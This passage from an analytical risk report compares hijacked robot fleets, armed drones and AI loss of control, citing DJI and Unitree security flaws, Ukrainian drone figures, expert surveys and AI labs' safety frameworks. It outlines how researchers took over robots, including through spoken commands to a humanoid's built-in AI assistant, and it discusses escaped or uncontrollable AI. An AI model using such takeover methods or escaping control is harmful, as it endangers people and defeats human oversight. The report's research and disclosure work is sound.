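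DJI took longer to fix other flaws. The Verge's *DJI will pay $30K to the man who accidentally hacked 7,000 Romo* reported in March that DJI had fixed a flaw that let people bypass the camera's PIN by late February, but expected to take up to another month to fix a more serious one, which The Verge chose not to describe. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found no evidence that anybody misused customers' data. The same post lists three security certifications that the Romo already held, but these had not prevented the problem.

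The patches also left the people who run the servers with their access. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, pointed out that storing the data in the United States doesn't stop DJI employees in China from reading it. In Sotos's terms, the February repair stopped a large and unknown number of outsiders from being able to command the fleet, but insiders still could. The outsiders didn't need much skill. Azdoufal is not a security professional, and an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, helped him work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI.

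### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised this year. On average, an attacker compromises 100 of them whether the flaws are separate or shared, as in the earlier example of a million cars.

The spread around the average depends on whether the machines share a flaw. If they are independent, the number compromised has a standard deviation of about 10, so the company can expect between 70 and 130 in almost any year. The chance of losing all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000, which is effectively zero. If they all share one flaw, there is a 99% chance that the company loses none and a 1% chance that it loses all 10,000.

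Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of machines. **The casualty figures in the table below are invented** and based on each compromised machine injuring one person and local hospitals being able to treat 500. The middle row is for a company that buys 1,000 machines from each of ten unrelated manufacturers, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw in each design.

| Flaws | Average number compromised | Chance of losing at least 1,000 | Chance of losing all 10,000 | Average number of people left untreated |
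|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate in every machine | 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Shared within each of ten designs | 100 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 | 52 |
| Shared by the whole fleet | 100 | 1% | 1% | 95 |

Buying from ten manufacturers makes it more likely that some machines will be hijacked in a given year, but almost impossible that all of them will be. That is worthwhile if the hospitals can cope with small emergencies, but not if even 1,000 hijacked machines would be a disaster. It also works only if the designs are unrelated, and products that look different can share software or a supplier.

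Real machines have both shared and independent weaknesses, but even a small shared part can account for most of the risk of losing the whole fleet. If a tenth of each machine's 1% risk came from a flaw common to the fleet, the chance of losing every machine would be one in a thousand. That is a tenth of what it would be if all the risk were shared, but far higher than if the machines failed independently. So a manufacturer that tests its robots one at a time and finds each 99% secure still doesn't know how likely it is to lose the whole fleet.

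### Unitree's humanoids

The Romo is too small and weak to hurt many people. Humanoid robots are stronger, and researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in the ones Unitree makes.

In an early incident involving Unitree's older models, hackers illegally obtained the management key for a remote-access service and used it to change data and programs on customers' machines, according to a company statement quoted in Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree said its newer models, including the humanoids, were unaffected.

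Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, reported critical vulnerabilities in the G1, a humanoid that Unitree sells widely to laboratories. According to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*, the most serious one let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of the robot by abusing the process that connects it to Wi-Fi. Every G1, along with other Unitree models, contained the same built-in encryption key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot had it for all of them.

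NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in a US government database of security flaws, lists two humanoids and two robot dogs with this weakness and says all Unitree models use software derived from one code base. Buying both dogs and humanoids from Unitree would therefore have given little protection against a shared flaw.

Finisterre and another researcher, Andreas Makris, published an attack on the same setup process in September 2025. They predicted that each infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them, creating "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". The version they published only restarted a robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). They went public after Unitree stopped replying to them. Alias Robotics' *Insecure Humanoids* later reported that updates had fixed minor problems but left critical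 ones open. Alias Robotics, which employs Mayoral-Vilches, works on robot security and so has an interest in the subject, but the government database supports the basic finding.

The first report of one robot compromising another came from GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, later in 2025. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) describes how Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai, of the security company Darknavy, used spoken commands to take over a Unitree humanoid through its built-in AI assistant. In less than three minutes, the robot used a short-range wireless link to compromise a second one that had no internet connection. On the researchers' command, a hijacked robot walked up to a dummy and punched it to the ground.

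The second robot matters to anyone who relies on isolation, because being offline did not protect it from a robot nearby. But the account is second-hand, and a reader commenting on Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* thought the press had merged separate attacks on different robots into one chain, and asked for a better source. The takeover of a single robot is better established. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), a reporter for the Chinese outlet Yicai describes how a Unitree humanoid stopped obeying its controller after about a minute, then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

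Darknavy's team made larger claims at a hackers' congress in Hamburg that December. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of their talk, Qu says a flaw in Unitree's cloud service completed a route to full control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. If so, an attacker would not have needed to be near the robots. But heise online's *39C3* describes demonstrations on individual machines, and says a botnet of thousands is possible only "theoretically". It also gives the researchers' figure of more than 50,000 G1s sold, which is hard to reconcile with much lower market estimates of humanoid shipments.

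The team also showed that a stranger could take over a G1 through the radio link to its handheld controller. Unitree told the team it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware, so robots already in use will presumably keep the flaw.

### Two robots in one room

The best-documented case of spread came in August 2026, when the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over the G1 EDU, the version for research and education. One started over Bluetooth and needed that robot's secret key. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that Unitree's cloud service would give the key to anyone with a Unitree account, because it didn't check whether the robot belonged to that account. DJI's server had lacked the same kind of check six months earlier.

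A compromised G1 could repeat the attack on another G1 within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tried this with two robots in one room. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, says it is unclear how far such an attack would spread in practice, but worries about warehouses, laboratories and campuses where dozens of robots work close together.

The test shows that one robot can infect another, but with only two robots in the room, it can't show how far an outbreak would spread elsewhere. In epidemiology, that depends on R, which here is the average number of other robots that each compromised robot compromises. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches about 1 / (1 − R) robots in total, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of robots within range. Most homes have no humanoid, so R between homes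 must be close to zero. In a warehouse with fifty G1s, it could easily be above 1. Spread over Bluetooth would then probably stop at the edge of the site unless an infected robot walked or was moved elsewhere.

An attack through a central server doesn't depend on R. It can reach a robot in an isolated farmhouse as quickly as one in a warehouse. This makes the Romo case closer to RAND's scenario, even though the machines were far less dangerous.

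Unitree responded better to Laflamme than it had to earlier researchers. It began checking ownership in its cloud service by 6 August, paid him $5,000, and blocked the exact chain of steps he had demonstrated. The weaknesses inside the robot are harder to repair. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists software up to version 1.5.2 as affected. When The Hacker News reported the flaws on 28 August, it could not find a version confirmed to fix them. Nobody had confirmed whether other Unitree models were vulnerable.

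### A power cut and a recall

A fleet can also fail without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation caused a large power cut in San Francisco that disabled many traffic lights. Driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm what it has detected, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that the workers fell behind. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars normally send 5. If a power cut raises this to 20, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait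 another half hour.

The cars' shared weakness was the pool of people they all relied on for help. Asking for help when unsure is sensible, so no single car was defective in the ordinary sense. Stopping is also less safe for a fleet than for one car. RAND recommends that a malfunctioning robot move to the side of the road, but hundreds of stationary cars can block ambulances even if none hits anybody. Waymo said it would update the whole fleet to account for regional power cuts, using the same kind of central connection that worries people who study hijacking.

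In the best-known demonstration with a car, in July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile phone network to reach a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system. They cut its transmission from miles away while a Wired reporter, who had agreed to take part, drove it on a motorway in St Louis. They estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles on the road had the vulnerable system. In their technical paper, they wrote that somebody could make the attack spread automatically from car to car, and begged readers not to try.

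Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. It mailed owners USB sticks so they could install the repair themselves, while the phone company Sprint blocked the attack route on its network. DJI had a much easier time in 2026 because it could repair every vacuum from its own servers within about two weeks of finding the flaw. RAND's rule about cables would slow a repair like DJI's as much as it would slow an attack.

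### From control to injury

In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in homes in the United States and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse, according to Digitpatrox. The injuries in these reports were accidents. Xu told Yicai that an out-of-control robot had hurt a colleague's foot, and that a four-legged robot had run into children at a Beijing conference in August 2025. In none of these cases did a hijacker injure many people, and the security flaws may have made that look easier than it is.

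Some of the gap comes from the machines themselves. A 5 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, so all 6,700 together have about 1,500 joules. A G1 weighs roughly 41 kg and has about 80 joules at a brisk walk. One 1,500 kg car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 145,000 joules, nearly a hundred times the vacuum fleet's total. Energy is a crude measure of danger, because a humanoid could pick up a knife and a vacuum could help a burglar choose a house. But the comparison still shows why an attacker who wanted mass casualties would need cars or far more capable robots.

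Demonstrations on more dangerous machines have involved far fewer of them: 6,700 vacuums, two humanoids in a room, and one Jeep whose driver had volunteered. Dangerous machines may be harder to hijack in bulk, and an engineer told Yicai that carmakers turn off many of the access points that robot makers leave open for developers. But the small numbers are weak evidence that a larger attack would fail, because responsible researchers would stop at one car even if they could reach half a million. The absence of any publicly known mass attack on cars since 2015 is better evidence, although most criminals want money and would make little from crashing strangers' cars, and a hostile state might wait for a war.

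For a funder, these cases make it look plausible that someone could hijack a fleet, but they give much less reason to think the result would be catastrophic. They also suggest that a small grant for inspections could help. DJI's and Unitree's servers checked that a customer was genuine but not which robot the customer owned. An inspector with two accounts, two robots and the manufacturer's cooperation could probably test for that mistake in a day.

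## Armed drones in large numbers

Armed drones are built to hurt people, whereas someone who hijacks household robots still has to find a way to do so. The two armies fighting in Ukraine now order these drones by the million. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for more than a decade that such machines could become weapons of mass destruction once they no longer need pilots.

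### One operator, a million weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after someone switches it on. Russell (2022) compares it to a chess program, whose programmers don't know which moves it will make. He excludes remote-controlled drones and defensive systems that shoot down missiles.

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, called a weapon scalable if its owner can increase its effect just by having more of it. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting that many soldiers takes roughly a whole country. Only a few people would be needed to acquire and program a million autonomous weapons.

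The number of weapons that can attack at once is the number of operators multiplied by the number each can supervise. A thousand pilots flying one drone each can have a thousand in the air. If software let each pilot supervise a hundred, they could have 100,000. If the weapons needed no supervision, only the supply of weapons would limit how many could attack at once.

Russell counts anything as a weapon of mass destruction if one person can type a command and kill a million people with it. He also warns that autonomous attacks could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, whereas even one nuclear explosion crosses one. Robotic tanks worry him much less. He told Breaking Defense that a new tank cost around $9 million and that there were far cheaper ways to flatten a city.

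The argument doesn't require a superintelligence or a machine that wants anything. Russell says a malicious AI like the one in the *Terminator* films was never the real problem. He also thinks both sides in the public debate worry too much about whether autonomous weapons would hit the wrong people, because a weapon that always hit its intended targets could still carry out a massacre.

Russell's claim about "just a few people" is stronger for governments, and for anyone who could seize control of a government's weapons, than for terrorists working alone. Autonomy removes the need for pilots, but somebody still has to make, store, maintain and transport a million weapons. A small group without a factory would have to buy them, steal them or take over an army's. Russell himself warned that a software update or a cyberattack could change the balance between two robot-armed countries overnight.

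### Cost, production, delivery and defence

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, asked whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within minutes to several years. This threshold is far below the end of civilisation, but they concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach even that in the near future unless political, economic or technological conditions changed.

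Maas and colleagues discuss a cost estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He assumed that each weapon would cost $100, half would succeed, and delivery would double the total cost. An attack with 100,000 casualties would then cost $40 million, or $400 per casualty. Estimates for a North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people, so a warhead with the same effect would cost about $130 to $380 per death, not counting the missile. Maas and colleagues judge that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. They add that drones might still appeal to buyers who can't get nuclear material.

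In their argument about production, they cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Civilian sales were about five million in 2020. They wrote that if all those civilian supply chains switched to weapons, attacks that killed a million people could become possible. But because the military market was small, they thought buying enough weapons would probably be hard for a decade or so.

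They say less about delivery. Very small drones could be extremely numerous, but they can't fly far or carry much, so an attacker has to give up some range to use more of them. Their definition of a catastrophe also requires it to happen in several regions, and they doubt that terrorists could prepare an attack that large undetected.

Aguirre's cost estimate assumed that half the weapons would get through. If defenders stopped 95% of them, each casualty would cost ten times as much, about $4,000. Russell told Popular Science that he expected people to invent countermeasures, such as electromagnetic weapons or swarms of defending drones, but he felt that "we don't want to find out" whether anything would work against millions of attackers.

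All four obstacles are weakest when a government attacks its own population. It needs no long-distance delivery, and its victims have no air defences. Maas and colleagues list internal repression and genocide among the cases that need more research. But their definition requires deaths in several regions of the world, so it would exclude a genocide within one country, however many people died.

### Millions of drones, mostly with pilots

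The production argument went out of date within about two years. Zadorozhnyy (2025) reports in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* that Ukraine's army expected to receive three million first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching live video from the drone, by the end of 2025. That was nearly two and a half times as many as in 2024. Janes was presumably counting larger and more expensive aircraft, but armies turned out to want small ones in large numbers.

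The figures for 2026 are higher still. Ukraine's industry can make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the country's National Security and Defence Council (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*, 2026). A serving soldier and former member of parliament puts Ukraine's planned total at 8 to 9 million (*Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, UA.News, 2026). Russia plans to make 7.3 million, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief (*Сырский*, Новини.LIVE, 2026).

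These figures are plausible, though they are plans and capacities rather than counts of finished drones, and the Russian figure comes from Russia's enemy. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries of all types of drones were running at almost 3.7 times the 2025 level by October. Limited production is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt that a large state could have a million drones.

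Armed drones already kill many soldiers. Ukraine's security council attributes about 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones, and Новини.LIVE reports a Ukrainian claim that more than 35,000 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in April 2026. If both claims are right, and the 60% applies to people rather than equipment, FPV drones killed or seriously wounded about 21,000 soldiers that month. At that rate, they would kill or seriously wound about 250,000 in a year, well short of a million deaths.

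The United Nations counts only the civilian casualties in Ukraine that it can verify. Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) gives the totals for October 2026, and the Bulgarian report *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026) gives most of the breakdown by weapon. The row for other causes was calculated by subtraction.

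| Weapon | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and long-range drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Other causes | 35 | 162 | 8% |
| Total | 372 | 1,981 | 100% |

The first row combines missiles with drones, so these figures can't show the total number of civilians killed by drones. Short-range drones caused nearly 30% of civilian casualties in September 2025, according to UN News' *Civilians in Ukraine face death and injury amid new attacks* (2025). A year later, UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026) put the share at 23%. But the number of people killed or injured by short-range drones rose from roughly 360 to 562, because total casualties grew faster than the drones' share fell.

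All weapons together killed 2,526 civilians and wounded 12,162 in 2025, according to The Insider's *2026 is already the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, they killed 2,957 and wounded 17,218. Confining a superintelligence would not have prevented these deaths and injuries, because people ordered the attacks.

Russell's argument depends on how many of these drones can attack without a pilot. The production figures don't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones, but most drones still seem to need a pilot. Ukraine says its operators flew almost 357,000 missions in April and suppressed more than 7,700 positions of enemy drone pilots. An army would have little reason to target pilots if the drones didn't need them. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists told the Associated Press that armed drones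 had struck targets independently in some conflict zones but that such use wasn't widespread. The activists are campaigning for a ban and would gain from saying it was widespread, so their statement is fairly good evidence that it isn't.

The need for pilots limits the scale of drone attacks. Ukraine's April total comes to about 12,000 missions a day. If each crew flew four missions a day, an invented figure, that would take about 3,000 crews, and launching a million drones in one day would take 250,000. Partial autonomy would gradually reduce the number of crews needed, so the number of weapons each operator can supervise would be a better warning sign than the number of weapons made.

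The published figures also don't show how many drones share a network. A link between one pilot and one drone doesn't connect that drone to a central server that can command all the drones. More than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPV drones, so a single flaw would probably affect only part of the stock, unless many of the companies use the same component or software.

This protection may not last. Ukraine's security council lists artificial intelligence among the features its manufacturers are adding, and Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine to use battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. If the drones already in storage had suitable hardware, new software could remove the need for pilots much faster than factories could build new weapons.

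### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in March that the chair of the convention's expert group considered progress urgent, although the text under discussion was non-binding.

The expert group agreed on a report on 4 September. In the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair says the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires human judgement and control, and covers risk reduction and accountability. Austria complained that the report had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said it saw no convincing case for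 new restrictions.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked member states to set aside one year to negotiate a binding agreement.

The conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Ukraine, one of the largest users of armed drones, was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding agreement, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН*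 (2026).

Some observers now want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. Russell predicted in 2022 that the issue would move to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need unanimity. He also described a compromise that would set a minimum size, banning only small autonomous weapons for use against people. Major powers could keep their autonomous submarines and tanks, but would give up the weapons that are easiest to use in enormous numbers. Russell considers this better than nothing, but fears a black market and constant pressure from manufacturers to weaken the limit.

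Inspectors would also have trouble verifying such a ban if piloted and autonomous drones differed mostly in software. And a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the piloted drones that cause so many of today's casualties.

### From mass killing to extinction

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin thinks extinction by drone swarms alone is technically possible but unlikely, and puts the probability at about 1%. Slaughterbots are the small killer drones in a 2017 film that Russell helped to make. Turchin doesn't say what period the estimate covers or how he reached it, so it is best read as a rough judgement.

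His simple model assumes ten billion people and one drone for each. At $30 a drone, the weapons alone would cost $300 billion, three times what he thinks a superpower would pay, so the price would have to fall to $10 or less, and perhaps below $1. Artificial general intelligence would also have to arrive late enough for somebody to build the swarm first, defences would have to lag behind, and armies would have to build swarms capable of attacking civilians everywhere. Even then, people on remote islands or in submarines might survive.

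Russia and Ukraine together plan to make about 16 million FPV drones in 2026. At that rate, making ten billion would take more than 600 years. If production doubled every year, the total would pass ten billion within ten years, but few industries can sustain that growth. Turchin's optimism about prices also depended on a forecast of 67 million consumer drone sales in 2021. Maas and colleagues give a figure of five million for 2020, which suggests that the forecast was far too high.

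Turchin is more worried about a world war in which drones, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases each kill people who would have survived the other two. But drones would be only one cause of death in such a war, and possibly a minor one.

He also argues that a large autonomous army would make superintelligence less necessary for a catastrophe. A fairly simple program, a hacker or a mistaken command could turn the weapons on everyone. So could an escaped AI that wasn't clever enough to invent weapons of its own.

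### AI near nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues think AI has a much greater potential to cause a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through autonomous weapons. Drone swarms would have to become far more destructive to cause one, whereas nuclear arsenals already exist, so AI would only have to make their use more likely. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Some studies suggest that even a limited nuclear exchange could put two billion people at risk of starvation, although scientists disagree about the effects on the climate.

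They describe six ways in which AI could raise the danger:

- Governments could let AI authorise launches or choose targets.
- Faster conflicts could leave leaders less time to think.
- AI could fail in supporting systems, such as the electricity grid.
- False information could mislead the people who decide.
- Attackers could use AI to break into command systems.
- Military AI in other areas could upset the balance between nuclear powers.

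The first is the most familiar, but Maas and colleagues find that few states seem interested in it. The others could cause a war even if people still made every launch decision. A government might even strike because it wrongly believed its rival's AI could destroy its missiles.

A small increase in the chance of nuclear war can outweigh a large chance of a drone attack. If AI added 0.1 percentage points (an invented figure) to the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 285 million people, it would cause an average of 285,000 extra deaths a year. An autonomous drone attack that killed a million people would need a yearly chance of 28.5% to do as much expected harm.

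Armed drones could also raise the risk of nuclear war, because a country that feared a drone attack on its nuclear forces might use those forces first. The resulting catastrophe could be much larger than any that drones could cause by themselves. A funder who mainly wants to reduce deaths from physical machines in the next few years has good reason to work on armed drones, including piloted ones. For a funder concerned with the end of civilisation, keeping AI from distorting nuclear decisions or shortening the time for them looks like the better investment. Both kinds of work can begin before a superintelligence exists.

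## What expert surveys and official rules put first

A funder who can't measure the two risks could ask experts which is worse, or copy the priorities that AI companies and governments have written down. Expert surveys are little help, because none of the main ones has offered a confined superintelligence or a hijacked fleet as an answer. The written rules cover both AI models and machines, but mostly in separate documents that different officials enforce.

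### Seventy-five researchers and five scenarios

The nearest thing to a ranking is now six years old. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe a questionnaire that they sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers, at leading AI safety and governance organisations or working independently. They received 75 answers. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been the cause:

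- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The survey called this scenario "Superintelligence".
- Several AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are powerful enough.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI turn a war between people into an existential catastrophe.
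- Somebody deliberately misuses AI to cause one.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely, so the similar medians don't show that respondents agreed the five were about equally likely. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave at least two of them 10% or less. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

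Respondents didn't trust their own figures much either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). "Other scenarios" had the highest median, and most of the scenarios people wrote in had no public write-up.

Of the specialists who answered the survey, 69% had lowered their probability for the single hostile machine scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and his colleagues caution that this may only mean other scenarios had come to seem likelier. Fear of AIs with the wrong goals was still common, since the median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined probability of 50%.

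A hijacked fleet could fall under several of these categories, because the survey sorted catastrophes by who or what was to blame rather than by the means used. It would count as war if a hostile state commandeered the robots, misuse if a terrorist group did, and superintelligence if an escaped AI did. The superintelligence scenario also doesn't specify whether anyone had tried to confine the machine. Even if the respondents had all agreed, a funder couldn't have learned from the survey which of the two risks deserves priority.

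The researchers themselves list overlap between the scenarios among the survey's limitations, and ask readers to treat the results only as "signposts".

### Later surveys ask about other things

Larger surveys have mostly covered how likely a catastrophe is, and much less how it would happen. In the best-known ones, run by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction at roughly 5 to 10%, depending on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the results for one version of the question in the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The 1,321 who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large figures.

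Respondents to the same survey also rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. One scenario described a powerful AI with badly set goals that causes a catastrophe, but none described a confined AI or a hijacked network of machines. The ratings also combine probability with severity, so a likely but minor harm can outrank an unlikely disaster.

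In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI with other causes of extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Participants answered separate questions about nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, but AI was a single category.

These results come from different people in different years, so multiplying them doesn't give a reliable estimate of the superintelligence scenario's probability. If AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and 10% of that risk comes from the scenario, the product is 0.5%. But both figures are medians, and their product may not match anyone's opinion.

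Survey results depend at least as much on who answers as on the question. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave a median of about 50% on nearly the same question that got 5% from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, along with changes to the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys. Similarly, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that people who found the whole subject silly may not have responded to earlier surveys of experts.

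Technical skill also doesn't guarantee that a respondent has thought about the scenarios. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them. Field also notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible, a gap that Clarke and his colleagues had tried to fill five years earlier.

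To rank the two risks, a survey would need separate questions about whether the AI began in confinement and which effectors caused most of the deaths. It would also need a question about what another million dollars would achieve. Such a survey would be cheap, and seventy-five replies would be enough to start with.

### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the closest governments have come to a shared account of the science. They commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and this is its latest edition. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The writers had full control over the content.

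ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary for security professionals, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice. The headings group the risks by type and don't rank them. The report describes loss of control as a hypothesised risk in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. This definition doesn't depend on confinement, so it would include an AI that had been online from the first day.

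None of the three headings is about robots. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the experts found that models remain limited in tasks that involve the physical world. This is a reason not to expect a self-sufficient AI soon, but a much weaker reason to ignore hijacking, because a car already has software that can drive it and the hijacker only has to choose where it goes.

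A second international document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), gives loss of control its own heading in the chapter on risk assessment. Another heading covers secure infrastructure for evaluations, the area where the developers had problems with their test environments in 2026. None of the chapter's five headings mentions physical machines.

### What AI companies test for

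Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they look for in their models and the safeguards each capability would require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks, eight of which include conditions for halting development. None of the twelve comes from a company that mainly makes cars or robots.

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

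| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Two thresholds |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | No separate threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that undermines human control | Under study | Early-warning threshold | Threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | None | Exploratory threshold | None |
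| Hijacked or dangerous machines | None | None | None |

The last row is striking for Google DeepMind, which also makes AI models that control robots. But the frameworks do include machines in a few places under other names. One of OpenAI's biology thresholds covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, makes a dangerous organism without human help, which is close to RAND's worry about robots that can do laboratory work. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold includes attacks on military and industrial systems. Anthropic names robotics among the fields in which fully automated research could upset the balance of power, so its concern is more with a model that invents better robots than with one that steals existing ones. For now, though, it evaluates only research on AI itself.

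OpenAI's rules for choosing categories may explain why fleets are absent. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The attack RAND describes on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach might well reach that threshold. "New" means nobody could have produced the same result with the tools of 2021. Two researchers took control of a Jeep from miles away in 2015, so hijacking one model of car would probably fail this test. Coordinating trucks, drones and locomotives from different makers might pass it. The test for newness is a version of added risk, the measure Sotos used.

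OpenAI's cyber category already covers breaking into the fleet. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the highest cyber threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model could presumably attack the servers that update a million cars. But the framework doesn't measure how much harm the machines behind those servers could do.

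These documents are also less firm than they look. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at the highest cyber threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It can still pause whenever it considers that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

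### From company policy to law

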